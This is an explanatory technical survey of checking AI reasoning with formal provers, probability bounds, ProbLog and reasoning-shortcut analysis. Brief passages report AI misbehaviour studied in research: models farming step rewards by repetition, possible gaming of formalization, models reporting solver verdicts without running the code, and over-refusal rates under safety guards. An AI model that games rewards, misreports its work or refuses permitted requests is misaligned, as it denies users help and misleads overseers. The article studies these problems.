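A prover such as Lean then tests whether the conclusion follows from the dependencies. Each step may have at most four dependencies, which keeps the inferences small. A valid inference with the wrong rule name would presumably pass, because the prover tests only the conclusion. The model earns 1 point for a right answer with every step verified, 0.3 for a right answer with an unverified step, and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format.

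With this reward, 93.0% of answers were right, and 76.1% were both right and soundly reasoned. On a harder set of problems, the share that were both rose from 11.9% to 56.1%. Chen and colleagues also tried having the model write complete Lean proofs. Few compiled, and those that did were often a single automatic command unrelated to the written reasoning. The short records worked better because the model only has to state what follows from what, and Lean fills in the proof.

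One limit is that the problems came with their premises already in logical notation, so most of the translation was done in advance. Another is that the records may leave out part of the written reasoning, so Chen and colleagues don't treat a full reward as proof that all of the reasoning is sound.

Models that already write Lean well can learn directly from Lean's checks. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats every command that Lean accepts as a verified step, even if the proof later fails, so a nearly complete proof still provides useful feedback.

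A model rewarded for valid steps can collect the reward by repeating itself. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards only steps that are both valid and new. A step is new if the clues entail it but the previous steps alone do not, and if it doesn't just restate a clue. Suppose the clues are V, V→F and F→G. Deriving F earns the reward, but then writing F again, or "F or V", earns nothing. Deriving G next earns the reward, because F doesn't entail G without the third clue.

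If the model's version of the clues is consistent and gives a unique answer, the solver's part of the reward is:

(0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy) × (0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency − 0.15 × contradiction)

Consistency means that the steps agree with the final answer. The model also gets up to 0.85 for accuracy and correct format. Ali and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on logic-grid puzzles, such as matching five neighbours to five different pets. The model solved 67.3% of puzzles when rewarded only for the answer and its format, and 73.7% with the full reward. It solved 61.4% without the novelty term, so checking for contradictions without rewarding progress did worse than using no solver. Without that term, its failed attempts averaged 49 steps, compared with nine under the full reward.

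Feng and colleagues also used VeriCoT's verdicts for training. When they trained a small model to prefer chains of reasoning that passed the check over those that failed, the pass rate rose by about four points on both datasets they tried, but accuracy changed by less than one point. Cao and colleagues' model calls formal tools as it reasons and reads the results, but its training depends less on the solver than this may suggest, because the "logical correctness" reward only compares the final answer with the right one.

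### A valid proof of the wrong sentence

The Charlie example contains a small translation error. The document's rule has no date, but the formula for it refers to a person's age in 2023, and the formula for "Charlie qualifies" has no date. If someone asked about 2030, when Charlie will be at least 24, the same formulas would still prove, through valid steps, that he qualifies.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls such a result a "confidently wrong certificate". Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove that the formulas follow from the premises, but can't guarantee that the formulas or the premises match the text.

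Translation errors can make the check reject a good step or pass a bad one. *LOGICPO* (2025) found that models often used two different names for one idea in successive sentences. If the valve is "open" in one sentence and "not shut" in the next, and the model makes these separate atoms, the proof fails and the check rejects a good step. The same models also mistranslated "neither … nor". If "neither the valve nor the bypass is open" becomes "the valve and the bypass are not both open", the formula is weaker than the sentence. A weaker premise may block a good proof, while a weaker conclusion is easier to prove than the real claim, so a bad step can pass.

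How often this happens depends heavily on the text and the model. *FOL-Proof* (2026) compared translations by language models with reference formulas. On three sets of simple artificial sentences, 66.1% to 73.6% matched, but on a harder set of 3,000 translations, only 23.1% did. Another 1,288 of the harder set were malformed, which a program can detect immediately. The remaining 1,000 or so were well formed but had the wrong meaning, and a solver would have accepted them.

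The newest models do far better on mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on translating textbook statements into Lean. Lean accepted 94.3% and 96.0% of their translations, respectively, as well formed, and an older model, GPT-5.2, judged 83.3% of each model's translations faithful. Most of the 11 to 13 point gap comes from GPT-5.2 rejecting correct but unusual translations. When people reviewed the rejected translations, they found real errors amounting to only 0.5% and 1.4% of all well-formed translations. The true rates could be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The models may also have seen these public textbooks in training, and mathematical prose is more precise than a refund policy.

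Checkers also err in the safe direction, by failing to accept correct proofs. For *LeanSide* (2026), experts reviewed 137 proofs that people had written in ordinary language and a system had checked using Lean. The system had marked 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs as wrong and another four as incomplete.

A model might also choose a convenient formula on purpose so that its proof succeeds. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) looked for this in 303 logic problems and found no systematic cheating when one model wrote both the formulas and the proof. The model's answers were right 94% to 98% of the time. Splitting the two jobs between separate stages changed where the unfaithful translations occurred but did not remove them.

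A well-formed translation with the wrong meaning is hard to repair because the solver gives no error message for it. The system in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) translates again, without feedback, whenever the solver's verdict disagrees with the known right answer. That works on a benchmark, but a deployed check has no answer key. ARc compares several translations, which requires no answer key but misses errors that all the translations share. *FOL-Proof* tests a fixed procedure for comparing sentence and formula that doesn't rely on a language model's judgment. Its verdicts agreed with the reference for 99.7% of the translations in the hard set. It is not yet clear how well the procedure works on prose with less regular grammar.

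The program around the model must also check that the solver runs. *Know Your Limits* (2026) asked models to write solver code for legal questions and report the outcome. In 15.3% of cases for a GPT model and 52.5% for a Qwen model, the model reported "entailment" or "contradiction" without running the code, which gave "neutral" when it was run.

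## How uncertainty passes through a proof

VeriCoT and ARc accept a conclusion once it follows from premises they treat as true, but none of the valve premises is certain. The valve network gives V a probability of 0.95, and the engineers estimate that V→F holds in 98% of cases and F→G in 99%. The classical derivation shows that G is true if all three premises are, but it doesn't give the probability of G when any of them might be false.

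### The sum of the uncertainties

The uncertainty of a statement A is the probability that A is false, u(A) = 1 − P(A). A result usually associated with the logician Ernest Adams limits how much uncertainty a valid argument can pass on. If the premises A₁, …, Aₙ entail the conclusion C, then:

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with first establishing this in 1966. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, credits Adams with recognising its importance and gives a short proof:

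1. If a single premise entails a conclusion, the conclusion is at least as probable as the premise, because it is true in every case where the premise is true.
2. "And" can join several premises into one.
3. "A and B" is false only when A is false or B is false. The probability of this is at most u(A) + u(B), since the sum counts cases where both are false twice.
4. Repeating step 3 brings in the remaining premises one at a time.

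Edgington illustrates step 3 with two broken matches lying lengthwise in a matchbox. If the box has length 1 and the matches have lengths 0.9 and 0.8, they must overlap by at least 0.7. In the same way, two statements with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 are both true with probability at least 0.7.

For the valve, the uncertainties add up to 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08, so G has a probability of at least 0.92. The premises' probabilities can't guarantee more than that, as these 100 moments show:

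| Moments | V | F | G | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | true | true | true | none |
| 5 | false | false | false | V |
| 2 | true | false | false | V→F |
| 1 | true | true | false | F→G |

Each premise has its stated probability here, and G is false in exactly eight moments. Adams and Levine's *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* shows that such a worst case exists whenever the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them. If the premises' uncertainties sum to more than 1, the conclusion has probability zero in the worst case. In the valve example, G also can't have a probability above 0.99, because F→G is false 1% of the time and G is false whenever F→G is.

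V→F is false only when V is true, so the two premises are never false together. Their uncertainties therefore add, and the probability that both are true is exactly 1 − (0.05 + 0.02) = 0.93. Multiplying their probabilities instead gives 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. Multiplication is right for independent statements, but a material conditional is never independent of its own "if" part unless one of them is certain. The error is tiny here, but independence matters much more in longer proofs.

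### Longer proofs and spare premises

The guarantee weakens with every premise the proof uses. In this table, each premise has a probability of 0.99:

| Premises | Guaranteed probability of the conclusion | Probability that all premises are true, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.970 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.904 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.740 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.366 |

In general, if each premise has an uncertainty of ε, then 1/ε or more premises together guarantee nothing about the conclusion. The standard example is a lottery with a million tickets. "Ticket 1 won't win" is almost certain, and so is the same claim about every other ticket, but together these claims entail that no ticket will win. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, study a similar effect in probabilistic versions of rules such as modus ponens, where adding premises widens the range of possible probabilities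 for the conclusion.

Only premises that the proof uses count towards the sum, so 200 other rules about the plant would not weaken the guarantee for G. The proof or the minimal core is worth keeping because, without it, a program would have to add up the uncertainties of all 203 premises and would probably find no guarantee.

Premises beyond those a proof needs can lower the bound on the conclusion's uncertainty. Suppose three gauges each have an uncertainty of 0.05, and the conclusion is that at least two of them are right. Any two gauges are enough to prove this, which gives a bound of 0.10. Adams and Levine derive a lower bound of 0.075 by using all three. The conclusion is false only when at least two gauges are wrong, so its uncertainty is at most half the sum of the three gauges' uncertainties, which is 0.15.

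If the gauges fail independently, the uncertainty is only 0.007, so most of an engineer's confidence in a vote among three gauges depends on independence. Adams and Levine regard independence as an inductive assumption. The engineer can't derive it by logic and needs evidence that the gauges don't tend to fail together. Adams and Levine call a valid argument "deceptively deductive" if nothing about the conclusion's probability follows from its premises unless we assume independence.

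### Testing whether the numbers fit together

The bound also gives a consistency test for probabilities. If a set of statements cannot all be true, their uncertainties must add up to at least 1, because at least one of the statements is false in every possible case.

The statements V, V→F, F→G and ¬G cannot all be true. The gauge network gives ¬G a probability of 0.90, so the four uncertainties are:

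0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.18

This is far below 1, so the stated probabilities cannot all be right. The total has to rise by at least 0.82. Lowering the probability of ¬G from 0.90 to 0.08 or that of V from 0.95 to 0.13 would be enough. The test doesn't show which number to change, just as a minimal core doesn't show which of its members is false.

The engineers can prepare most of this test in advance. The two rules entail V→G, which therefore has an uncertainty of at most 0.03. Since V and V→G entail G, the probability of G can't be more than 0.03 below that of V:

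P(V) − P(G) ≤ 0.03

The difference between 0.95 and 0.10 is 0.85. If the rules were certain, the limit would be zero, which is the condition CCN+ enforces.

This test uses the probabilities directly, unlike the check with a cut-off. If the gauge network gave G a probability of 0.60, a cut-off of 0.5 would make both V and G true, and the check would pass. This test would flag the pair, because a probability of 0.95 for V, that the valve is open, requires a probability of at least 0.92 for G.

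Two well-calibrated networks can fail the test, because the 0.95 comes from one picture and the 0.10 from another. Even if the valve network is perfectly calibrated, 5% of the pictures it scores 0.95 show a closed valve, and the gauge will often read zero in those cases. But anyone who takes both pictures into account has to revise at least one of the four numbers.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the probabilities are consistent, either. Suppose a network gives the gauge readings "zero", "low" and "high" a probability of 0.4 each. No two of these can be true together, but the uncertainties of any two add up to 1.2, so every pair passes. All three together also pass, with a total of 1.8. Yet their probabilities add up to 1.2, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive readings can't add up to more than 1. A complete test gives each row of the truth table an unknown probability and uses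 linear programming to look for values that add up to 1 and match every stated probability. The number of unknowns doubles with each atomic sentence added to the table.

### When hypothetical syllogism fails

The calculations so far treat "V→F holds in 98% of cases" as the probability of a material conditional, which is true whenever the valve is closed. An engineer who opens the valve 100 times and sees water flow 98 times has instead measured the conditional probability of F given V, P(F|V), which is the probability of "V and F" divided by the probability of V.

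The probability of V→F can be very different from P(F|V). If the valve is open (V) 1% of the time and water never flows (F) when it is open, V→F is true 99% of the time but P(F|V) is 0. Pfeifer and Kleiter describe the general case, showing that if A is probably false, the material conditional A→B is probably true, but P(B|A) can still take any value from 0 to 1.

Hypothetical syllogism is valid for material conditionals but can fail completely for conditional probabilities. Suppose the plant has a bypass that carries water around the valve and past the gauge. Water that comes through the valve itself is only a trickle, too weak to move the needle. Here are 1,000 moments in which water is flowing:

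| Moments | Valve | Route of the water | Gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | closed | bypass | above zero |
| 10 | open | valve | zero |

Water flows in all ten moments when the valve is open, so P(F|V) = 1. The gauge reads above zero in 990 of the 1,000 moments when water flows, so P(G|F) = 0.99. But it reads zero in all ten moments when the valve is open, so P(G|V) = 0.

The material conditional V→G is still true in 99% of the moments, as Adams's bound requires. In all 990 of them it is true only because the valve is closed, so every pass is vacuous and an operator who has just opened the valve can't rely on the 99%.

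Adams (1965), in *The Logic of Conditionals*, warned that the standard use of propositional logic for everyday conditionals leads to fallacies. He argued that, under certain restrictions, the logic is safe except when the conclusion is a conditional and learning its "if" part would make someone withdraw a premise. Here, the premise "If water flows, the gauge reads above zero" is reasonable while nobody knows the valve's position, but anyone who learns that the valve is open has to withdraw it.

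### How much the conclusion can fall

In *Transitivity in coherence-based probability logic*, Gilio, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo (2016) prove that coherent values of P(F|V) and P(G|F) alone put no limit on P(G|V), even when both are exactly 1, and work out what more an engineer has to know. Probabilities are coherent if no set of bets at the corresponding odds guarantees a loss. When both values are 1, the chain can fail only if V has zero probability compared with F. The usual definition of conditional probability would then require dividing by zero, while the coherence approach still allows a value. Gilio, Over and colleagues (2024) give this as one reason for using the coherence approach.

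The missing quantity is t, the share of moments with an open valve among all moments in which the valve is open or water is flowing. With x for P(G|F) and y for P(F|V), and t above zero, the lowest coherent value of P(G|V) is:

xy − (1 − t)(1 − x)/t, or 0 if this is negative

The formula describes a worst case in which all the exceptions to "flowing water moves the needle" happen while the valve is open. In an example with x = 0.99 and y = 0.98, the valve is open in 100 of 1,000 moments. Water flows in 98 of those 100 and in all of the other 900, for a total of 998. One per cent of these 998 moments, about ten, are exceptions. If all of them fall among the 98, the gauge reads above zero in only 88 of the 100 open-valve moments.

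| Share of moments with an open valve (t) | Lowest possible P(G given V) |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.969 |
| 0.50 | 0.960 |
| 0.10 | 0.880 |
| 0.02 | 0.480 |
| 0.01 | 0 |

Chaining the two rules is therefore fairly safe if the valve is open for much of the time that water flows. The danger is in using a rule that engineers have tested mostly under other conditions.

The repaired rule replaces P(G|F) with P(G|V and F), the probability that the gauge reads above zero when the valve is open and water is flowing. If this is x and P(F|V) is y, then P(G|V) lies between xy and xy + 1 − y. The lower limit includes only the moments when water flows and the gauge reads above zero. The upper limit adds all the moments without flow, because the gauge may read above zero then for some other reason. If x is 0.99 and y is 0.98, P(G|V) lies between 0.970 and 0.990. In the bypass example, P(G|V and F) is 0, so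 the repaired rule correctly gives P(G|V) = 0.

Multiplying by P(V) gives a lower bound on P(G) of 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.922. The bound doesn't assume independence, because each factor is conditional on the previous ones.

Engineers can use P(G|F) in place of P(G|V and F) if the gauge responds only to the flow and not to where the water came from. Whether this is true depends on the plumbing, and it is false in the bypass example.

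Conditional probabilities also handle exceptions better than material conditionals. Let F be "water flows" and G be "the gauge reads above zero". If the material conditional F→G has a probability of 0.99, then "if water flows and the bypass around the gauge is open, the gauge reads above zero" has a probability of at least 0.99, even though all the water then misses the gauge. With conditional probabilities, P(G|F) can be 0.99 while the probability of G given F and an open bypass is 0. Pfeifer and Kleiter count this as an advantage, since the premises of a counterintuitive inference should not constrain the probability of its conclusion.

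### ProbLog and independent facts

Bounds leave a range of possible values, while many applications need a single number. ProbLog, the language on which DeepProbLog builds, produces one by adding assumptions. It extends Prolog, a language for writing logical rules, by attaching probabilities to facts. This program describes the valve with T ("the tank is full") and the bypass around the gauge:

```
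0.95::valve_open.
0.98::tank_full.
0.99::bypass_closed.
flow :- valve_open, tank_full.
gauge_up :- flow, bypass_closed.
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013), in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*, define the meaning of such a program in three steps. First, each fact is either included or left out, which gives eight selections for the valve. Second, the probability of a selection is the product of the probabilities of its choices. Third, the rules determine what else is true in each selection. The gauge reads above zero only in the selection that includes all three facts, so gauge_up has probability 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.922.

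ProbLog treats rules as definitions. An atom is true if and only if at least one of its rules applies, so the gauge reads zero unless something in the program makes it rise. Fierens and colleagues point out that the single rule "a if b" allows three combinations of truth values in classical logic but only one in a logic program, where both atoms are false. To allow for a stuck needle, a designer has to add it as a fact with its own rule.

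An atom can then have several proofs, and adding their probabilities would count some cases twice. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (Kimmig, Demoen and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a network with two routes from c to d. One is a direct link with a probability of 0.9. The other uses two links with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, so it is open with a probability of 0.4. Adding 0.9 and 0.4 gives 1.3, which cannot be a probability. ProbLog instead finds all the proofs by resolution and then calculates the probability that at least one succeeds. Here that is 0.9 for the direct route plus 0.4 × 0.1 for the cases in which only the longer route is open, which gives 0.94. This calculation can take far too long when many proofs overlap, so Kimmig and colleagues also provide approximations.

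The later version by Fierens and colleagues turns the program into a propositional formula and adds up the probabilities of the assignments that satisfy it, much as SPL calculates Z. It can also take observations into account. If an inspector confirms that the gauge reads zero, the probability of an open valve falls from 0.95 to 0.36. The probability of an empty tank rises from 0.02 to 0.26, and that of an open bypass from 0.01 to 0.13. An operator can use these figures to decide what to inspect first.

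All these products are correct only if the facts are independent. Kimmig and colleagues state this as an assumption, and *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2025) still includes it in the definition of a program. Shared noise can make the products badly wrong. Suppose two cameras watch the valve, and each misreads it 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. But if nearly all the errors come from fog that affects both cameras at once, both may be wrong in almost 5% of cases. "At least one camera is right" follows from "the first camera is right", so by Adams's bound its uncertainty is at most 0.05. Without independence, we can't guarantee a lower figure.

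The designer can repair the program by making the fog a fact:

```
0.04::fog.
0.0104::fault1.
0.0104::fault2.
wrong1 :- fog.
wrong1 :- fault1.
wrong2 :- fog.
wrong2 :- fault2.
```

Each camera is still wrong 5% of the time, but both are now wrong at once in 4.0% of cases, 16 times as often as before. Marra and colleagues reject the common claim that neuro-symbolic systems require independent concepts, because a program can include such shared causes. They argue that a particular model may assume independence, but the language can also express dependence. This is right about ProbLog, but a program can include only the shared causes that its designer has thought of and can estimate, and two networks that learned from the same pictures may share mistakes that nobody has identified.

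### PL-Guard

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, use ProbLog to check a chatbot's responses against a safety policy. ARc tests formulas that are either true or false, while PL-Guard keeps the language model's uncertainty about each atom. It works in five steps:

1. Before the system goes into service, someone turns the policy into atoms and rules. For the experiments, the researchers wrote these by hand with help from GPT-5.5. One rule is that a response is unsafe if the user asks about weapons and the response gives steps.
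2. The chatbot drafts a response.
3. For each atom, a language model receives the request, the draft and a description of the atom. PL-Guard reads off the probabilities that the model's next word is "True" or "False" and rescales them to add up to 1. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, the atom gets 0.75.
4. ProbLog calculates a probability for each rule.
5. If any rule for unsafe responses exceeds 0.5, the chatbot has to refuse or rewrite. Otherwise, if any rule for needless refusals exceeds 0.5, it has to answer helpfully. If neither happens, PL-Guard recommends keeping the draft.

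PL-Guard acts on the strongest single rule because a combined probability would grow with the number of rules. If the main policy's eight rules for unsafe responses were independent and each had a probability of 0.1, the probability that at least one applied would be 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57, and the chatbot would refuse although no rule had much support. If the rules were not independent, the combined probability could be anything from 0.1 to 0.8. The strongest rule's probability is the lower end of this range, so PL-Guard may miss a response that is moderately suspicious in several ways.

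The test used XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. Unsafe compliance is the share of unsafe prompts that received usable harmful help, and over-refusal is the share of safe prompts that the chatbot refused or answered with needless limits. Phi-3, an older 14-billion-parameter model, wrote all the responses and also judged the atoms. Chatterji and colleagues compared PL-Guard with the unguarded model and with two other safeguards. One put the policy into the prompt, and the other had Phi-3 judge its draft against the policy and revise it. A separate model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, graded the final responses. The last two columns show the results of a cruder grading based on stock phrases such as "I cannot".

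| Method | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal | Unsafe compliance, by phrases | Over-refusal, by phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded model | 22.0% | 2.0% | 41.5% | 14.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% | 38.5% | 15.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% | 0.0% | 34.0% |

PL-Guard prevented 43 of the unguarded model's 44 unsafe responses but added 31 needless refusals. Compared with the judge, it allowed 11 fewer unsafe responses but refused 23 more safe requests. Whether that is better depends on how much harm an unsafe response could do. Both PL-Guard and the judge took roughly 30 seconds per prompt.

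The grading is a weak point, because no person labelled the responses and the two methods often disagree. The judge's unsafe compliance rate is 6.0% by one method and 38.5% by the other. Phrase matching is less reliable because it can mistake a cautious answer for a refusal, but the Qwen model may also be biased. The experiment also doesn't show how much the logic contributed, because none of the alternatives used the same True and False scores without ProbLog. More detailed rules helped up to a point. With four atoms instead of 16, unsafe compliance was 2.0% and over-refusal was 16.4%. Both rates were the same with 24 atoms as with 16.

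One published example shows that a decision can depend on assuming independence. A user asked how to blow up a balloon, and the chatbot refused. PL-Guard gave "the response refuses" a probability of 0.867 and "the context is benign" 0.621. ProbLog multiplied them and got 0.539, just above the threshold of 0.5, so the chatbot had to answer. But both scores came from the same model reading the same text, so they may well not be independent. Without that assumption, the probability that both are true could be anywhere from 0.488 to 0.621, which could put it on either side of the threshold.

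The scores are uncalibrated, as Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge, and even scores calibrated on familiar data may not stay calibrated when conditions change. In another example, a user requested someone else's official record. PL-Guard gave "the request is harmful" a probability of 0.060 and "the response is harmful" 0.107, so the rule for unsafe responses came out at 0.006, and the chatbot kept its draft, which directed the user to the right government office. The Qwen model graded the response as unsafe. The researchers think it was arguably acceptable, but they also attribute the low scores to the lack of any atom covering privacy or whether the user had permission to see the record.

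## When the rules are obeyed but the symbols are wrong

Giving V a probability of 0.95 allows for a network that sometimes misreads a picture, but it still relies on the output named V being about the valve. That is safe to assume if the network was trained on pictures that people had labelled "open" or "closed". Many neuro-symbolic systems are trained without such labels. The network predicts concepts (the atoms or values the rules work on), and the rules compute a final label from them. Because labelling every concept is expensive, training compares only the final label with the right answer, so a concept's name can become attached to the wrong thing.

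Suppose the engineers replace the two cameras with one that shows both the valve and the gauge, and train a new network with outputs V and G. Nobody labels the valve or the gauge, but the plant's log records whether V→G held at each moment. A network that reads both correctly will match the log. So will a network whose output V is true whenever the gauge is at zero and whose output G is true whenever the valve is closed. This second network tests ¬G→¬V, which is equivalent to V→G, so its alarms are right on every picture. But an engineer who used its output V to count the hours the valve had been open would actually count the hours the gauge had been at zero.

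### What a reasoning shortcut is

The network with the exchanged outputs has learned a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, define the term with two functions. The function β gives the label that the rules assign to a combination of concepts. The function α gives the concepts that the network outputs when the true concepts are g. If a network can learn α, then α is a reasoning shortcut when:

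- α(g) differs from g for at least one combination g, and
- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

In the valve example, α turns (V, G) into (¬G, ¬V).

Digit addition is the standard example. A network reads two handwritten digits, a program adds them, and the training label is the sum. Suppose the training set contains only 4 + 5, labelled 9, and 3 + 2, labelled 5. A network that reads 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right, since 5 + 4 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits sum to 9 and six sum to 5, so 60 readings fit the data and 59 of them are shortcuts.

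More examples can remove these shortcuts. An example of 5 + 5, labelled 10, forces the network to read 5 correctly, and the sum of 9 then forces it to read 4 correctly. An example of 5 + 3, labelled 8, does the same for 3 and therefore for 2. If every pair of digits occurs and the same network reads both images, no shortcut is left, because each digit added to itself gives a different sum.

In other tasks, even complete data leaves shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues use a simplified driving rule under which a car must stop exactly when there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and vice versa still gives "stop" in every case where it should. A red light alone, a pedestrian alone, and both together all lead to "stop". A network that reads the whole scene at once could map each of these three combinations to any of the three, which gives 3³ = 27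 readings that all produce the correct labels, and 26 of them are shortcuts. In general, M combinations that share a label multiply the number of readings by M^M.

The confusion becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network with different rules. Marconato and colleagues imagine installing it in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The network classifies a pedestrian as a red light, and the ambulance drives on.

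### Why accuracy and rule checks miss shortcuts

Label accuracy can't reveal a shortcut on data like the training data, because a shortcut by definition gives the correct labels there. The training loss is the same for the shortcut and for the correct interpretation of the symbols, so minimizing it doesn't favor either.

Checking the rules doesn't catch wrong concepts either, because the program computes the label from whatever concepts the network supplies, so the two always agree. "Red light, therefore stop" obeys the driving rule even if the picture shows a pedestrian and no traffic light. A constraint layer also misses such errors because it compares outputs only with each other. For the same reason, it can return a valid path whose total weight is far above the minimum.

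Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, describe a test in which a network read the handwritten digits in 4×4 Sudoku grids but was trained only on labels recording whether each grid was valid. One earlier method classified 75.8% of grids correctly but read only 31.8% of the digits correctly. This can happen because swapping any two digits throughout a valid grid, such as the 1s and 2s, leaves it valid, so 24 ways of naming the four digits fit the labels equally well.

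Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts do no harm if the user needs only accurate labels that obey the rules. Such labels are rarely enough for a safety check, because an operator who gets an alarm also wants to know what caused it.

### Symbol correctness

In *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, Bembenek and Murray (2024) call a model symbol correct on an input if the symbols it passes to the rules match the true ones, and output correct if its final answer is right. If the rules are right, symbol correctness guarantees output correctness, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, a network that reads 5 and 3 as 4 and 4 still gets the right sum, 8. If someone replaces the addition with subtraction, this network would answer 0, while a symbol-correct one would answer 2 without further training.

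A solver can prove that a program for adding two digits always returns a sum at least as large as each digit. Bembenek and Murray point out that, without symbol correctness, this proof covers only the digits the network predicted, not the ones on the page.

The same thing happens in the valve example with the exchanged outputs. When the gauge reads zero, the network outputs V. The program then applies V→F and derives F, that water is flowing. This is a valid use of modus ponens, but the conclusion is unsupported because nothing in it depends on the valve. Mistranslating a sentence into a formula causes the same kind of error, but then a reader can at least compare the formula with the sentence.

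Bembenek and Murray argue that, for some rules, training on final labels can't guarantee symbol correctness, whatever the network or training method. Their example is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every output right, even though all its symbols are wrong. The result assumes that the network has no other source of information about the symbols, so it doesn't apply to an image model that has already learned from labelled pictures what a pedestrian looks like. Further training on final labels alone could still change what that model's outputs mean.

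### Shortcuts as a constraint problem

A designer can look for shortcuts before training the network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, from April 2026, treats the search as a constraint problem in which each network output must be assigned one concept. The rules and training labels limit which assignments are allowed, and every allowed assignment other than the intended one is a shortcut.

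Its smallest example has three outputs and works like a pump that cycles through filling, holding and draining. Suppose the network can tell three kinds of picture apart, A, B and C, but doesn't know their names. The rules state that B is the phase after A, and that C is the phase after B. There are six ways to assign the names:

| A | B | C | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| fill | hold | drain | obeyed (intended) |
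| hold | drain | fill | obeyed |
| drain | fill | hold | obeyed |
| fill | drain | hold | broken |
| hold | fill | drain | broken |
| drain | hold | fill | broken |

Two shortcuts remain, and both come from a symmetry, a renaming that turns every permitted assignment into another permitted one. Here the symmetry moves each name one phase along the cycle. A designer who tested only for pairs of concepts that could change places would miss both shortcuts, because exchanging any two names breaks a rule. The paper proves that a task must pass this exchange test to be free of shortcuts, and uses the example to show that passing isn't sufficient. Establishing that A is "fill" rules out both shortcuts and leaves only the intended row.

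Rules that split into unconnected groups need more outputs fixed. In another example, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, the first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight assignments use each digit once and obey both rules. One is intended, and the other seven are shortcuts. Fixing the second output as 1 leaves two assignments, because the first and last can still swap. (The paper's introduction says four, but its appendix correctly lists two.) Fixing the first output as well leaves only the intended assignment.

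The designer can automate the search by writing the rules for a solver, excluding the intended assignment and asking for another that satisfies the rules. If there is none, the task has no shortcuts of the kind the search covers. Otherwise, a repair program takes one shortcut, picks an output where the shortcut differs from the intended assignment, fixes that output to its intended value and searches again. Each round removes at least one shortcut, so the process ends, but finding the smallest possible repair is NP-hard. The table gives results for six of the eight benchmark tasks.

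| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts that use each concept once | Outputs fixed by the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two digits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of digits from 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Patterns of shapes (Kandinsky) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
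| Driving (SDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | repair failed |

The searches all took about half a second or less, partly because the program stopped counting at 10,000. For the shape and driving tasks, the researchers used only two to eight invented training examples, and real training data would rule out more assignments. The repairs are less useful than their success rate suggests. On BDD-OIA, the program had to fix all 21 outputs, which amounts to specifying the meaning of every concept by hand. The program also fixes outputs only on paper, so someone still has to train the network on labelled pictures of each concept.

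### Why independent predictions commit to one reading

If the data doesn't determine which reading is right, a network should divide its probability between them. Most neuro-symbolic systems can't do this, because they predict each concept independently and multiply the probabilities.

XOR shows why. Suppose the two images show a 0 and a 1, so the label is "different". The readings (0, 1) and (1, 0) both fit, and an honest network would give each a probability of 0.5. A network with independent outputs can only express this doubt by giving each image a probability of 0.5 of being a 1. Multiplying then gives all four combinations 0.25, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the probability of "different" falls to 0.5. If p and q are the probabilities that the first and second images show a 1, the probability of "different" is:

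p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

This equals 1 only if one of the two is 1 and the other is 0. So the network can assign probability 1 to the correct label only if it also assigns probability 1 to a value for each digit, whether or not those values are correct.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained such a network 20 times. All 20 runs learned to predict the labels, but 11 of them read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. The paper also proves a general limit. Independent outputs can express doubt between readings only if the doubtful readings consist of some fixed concepts together with every combination of the others. This happens when the label depends on some concepts and not at all on the rest, which is rarely a useful task.

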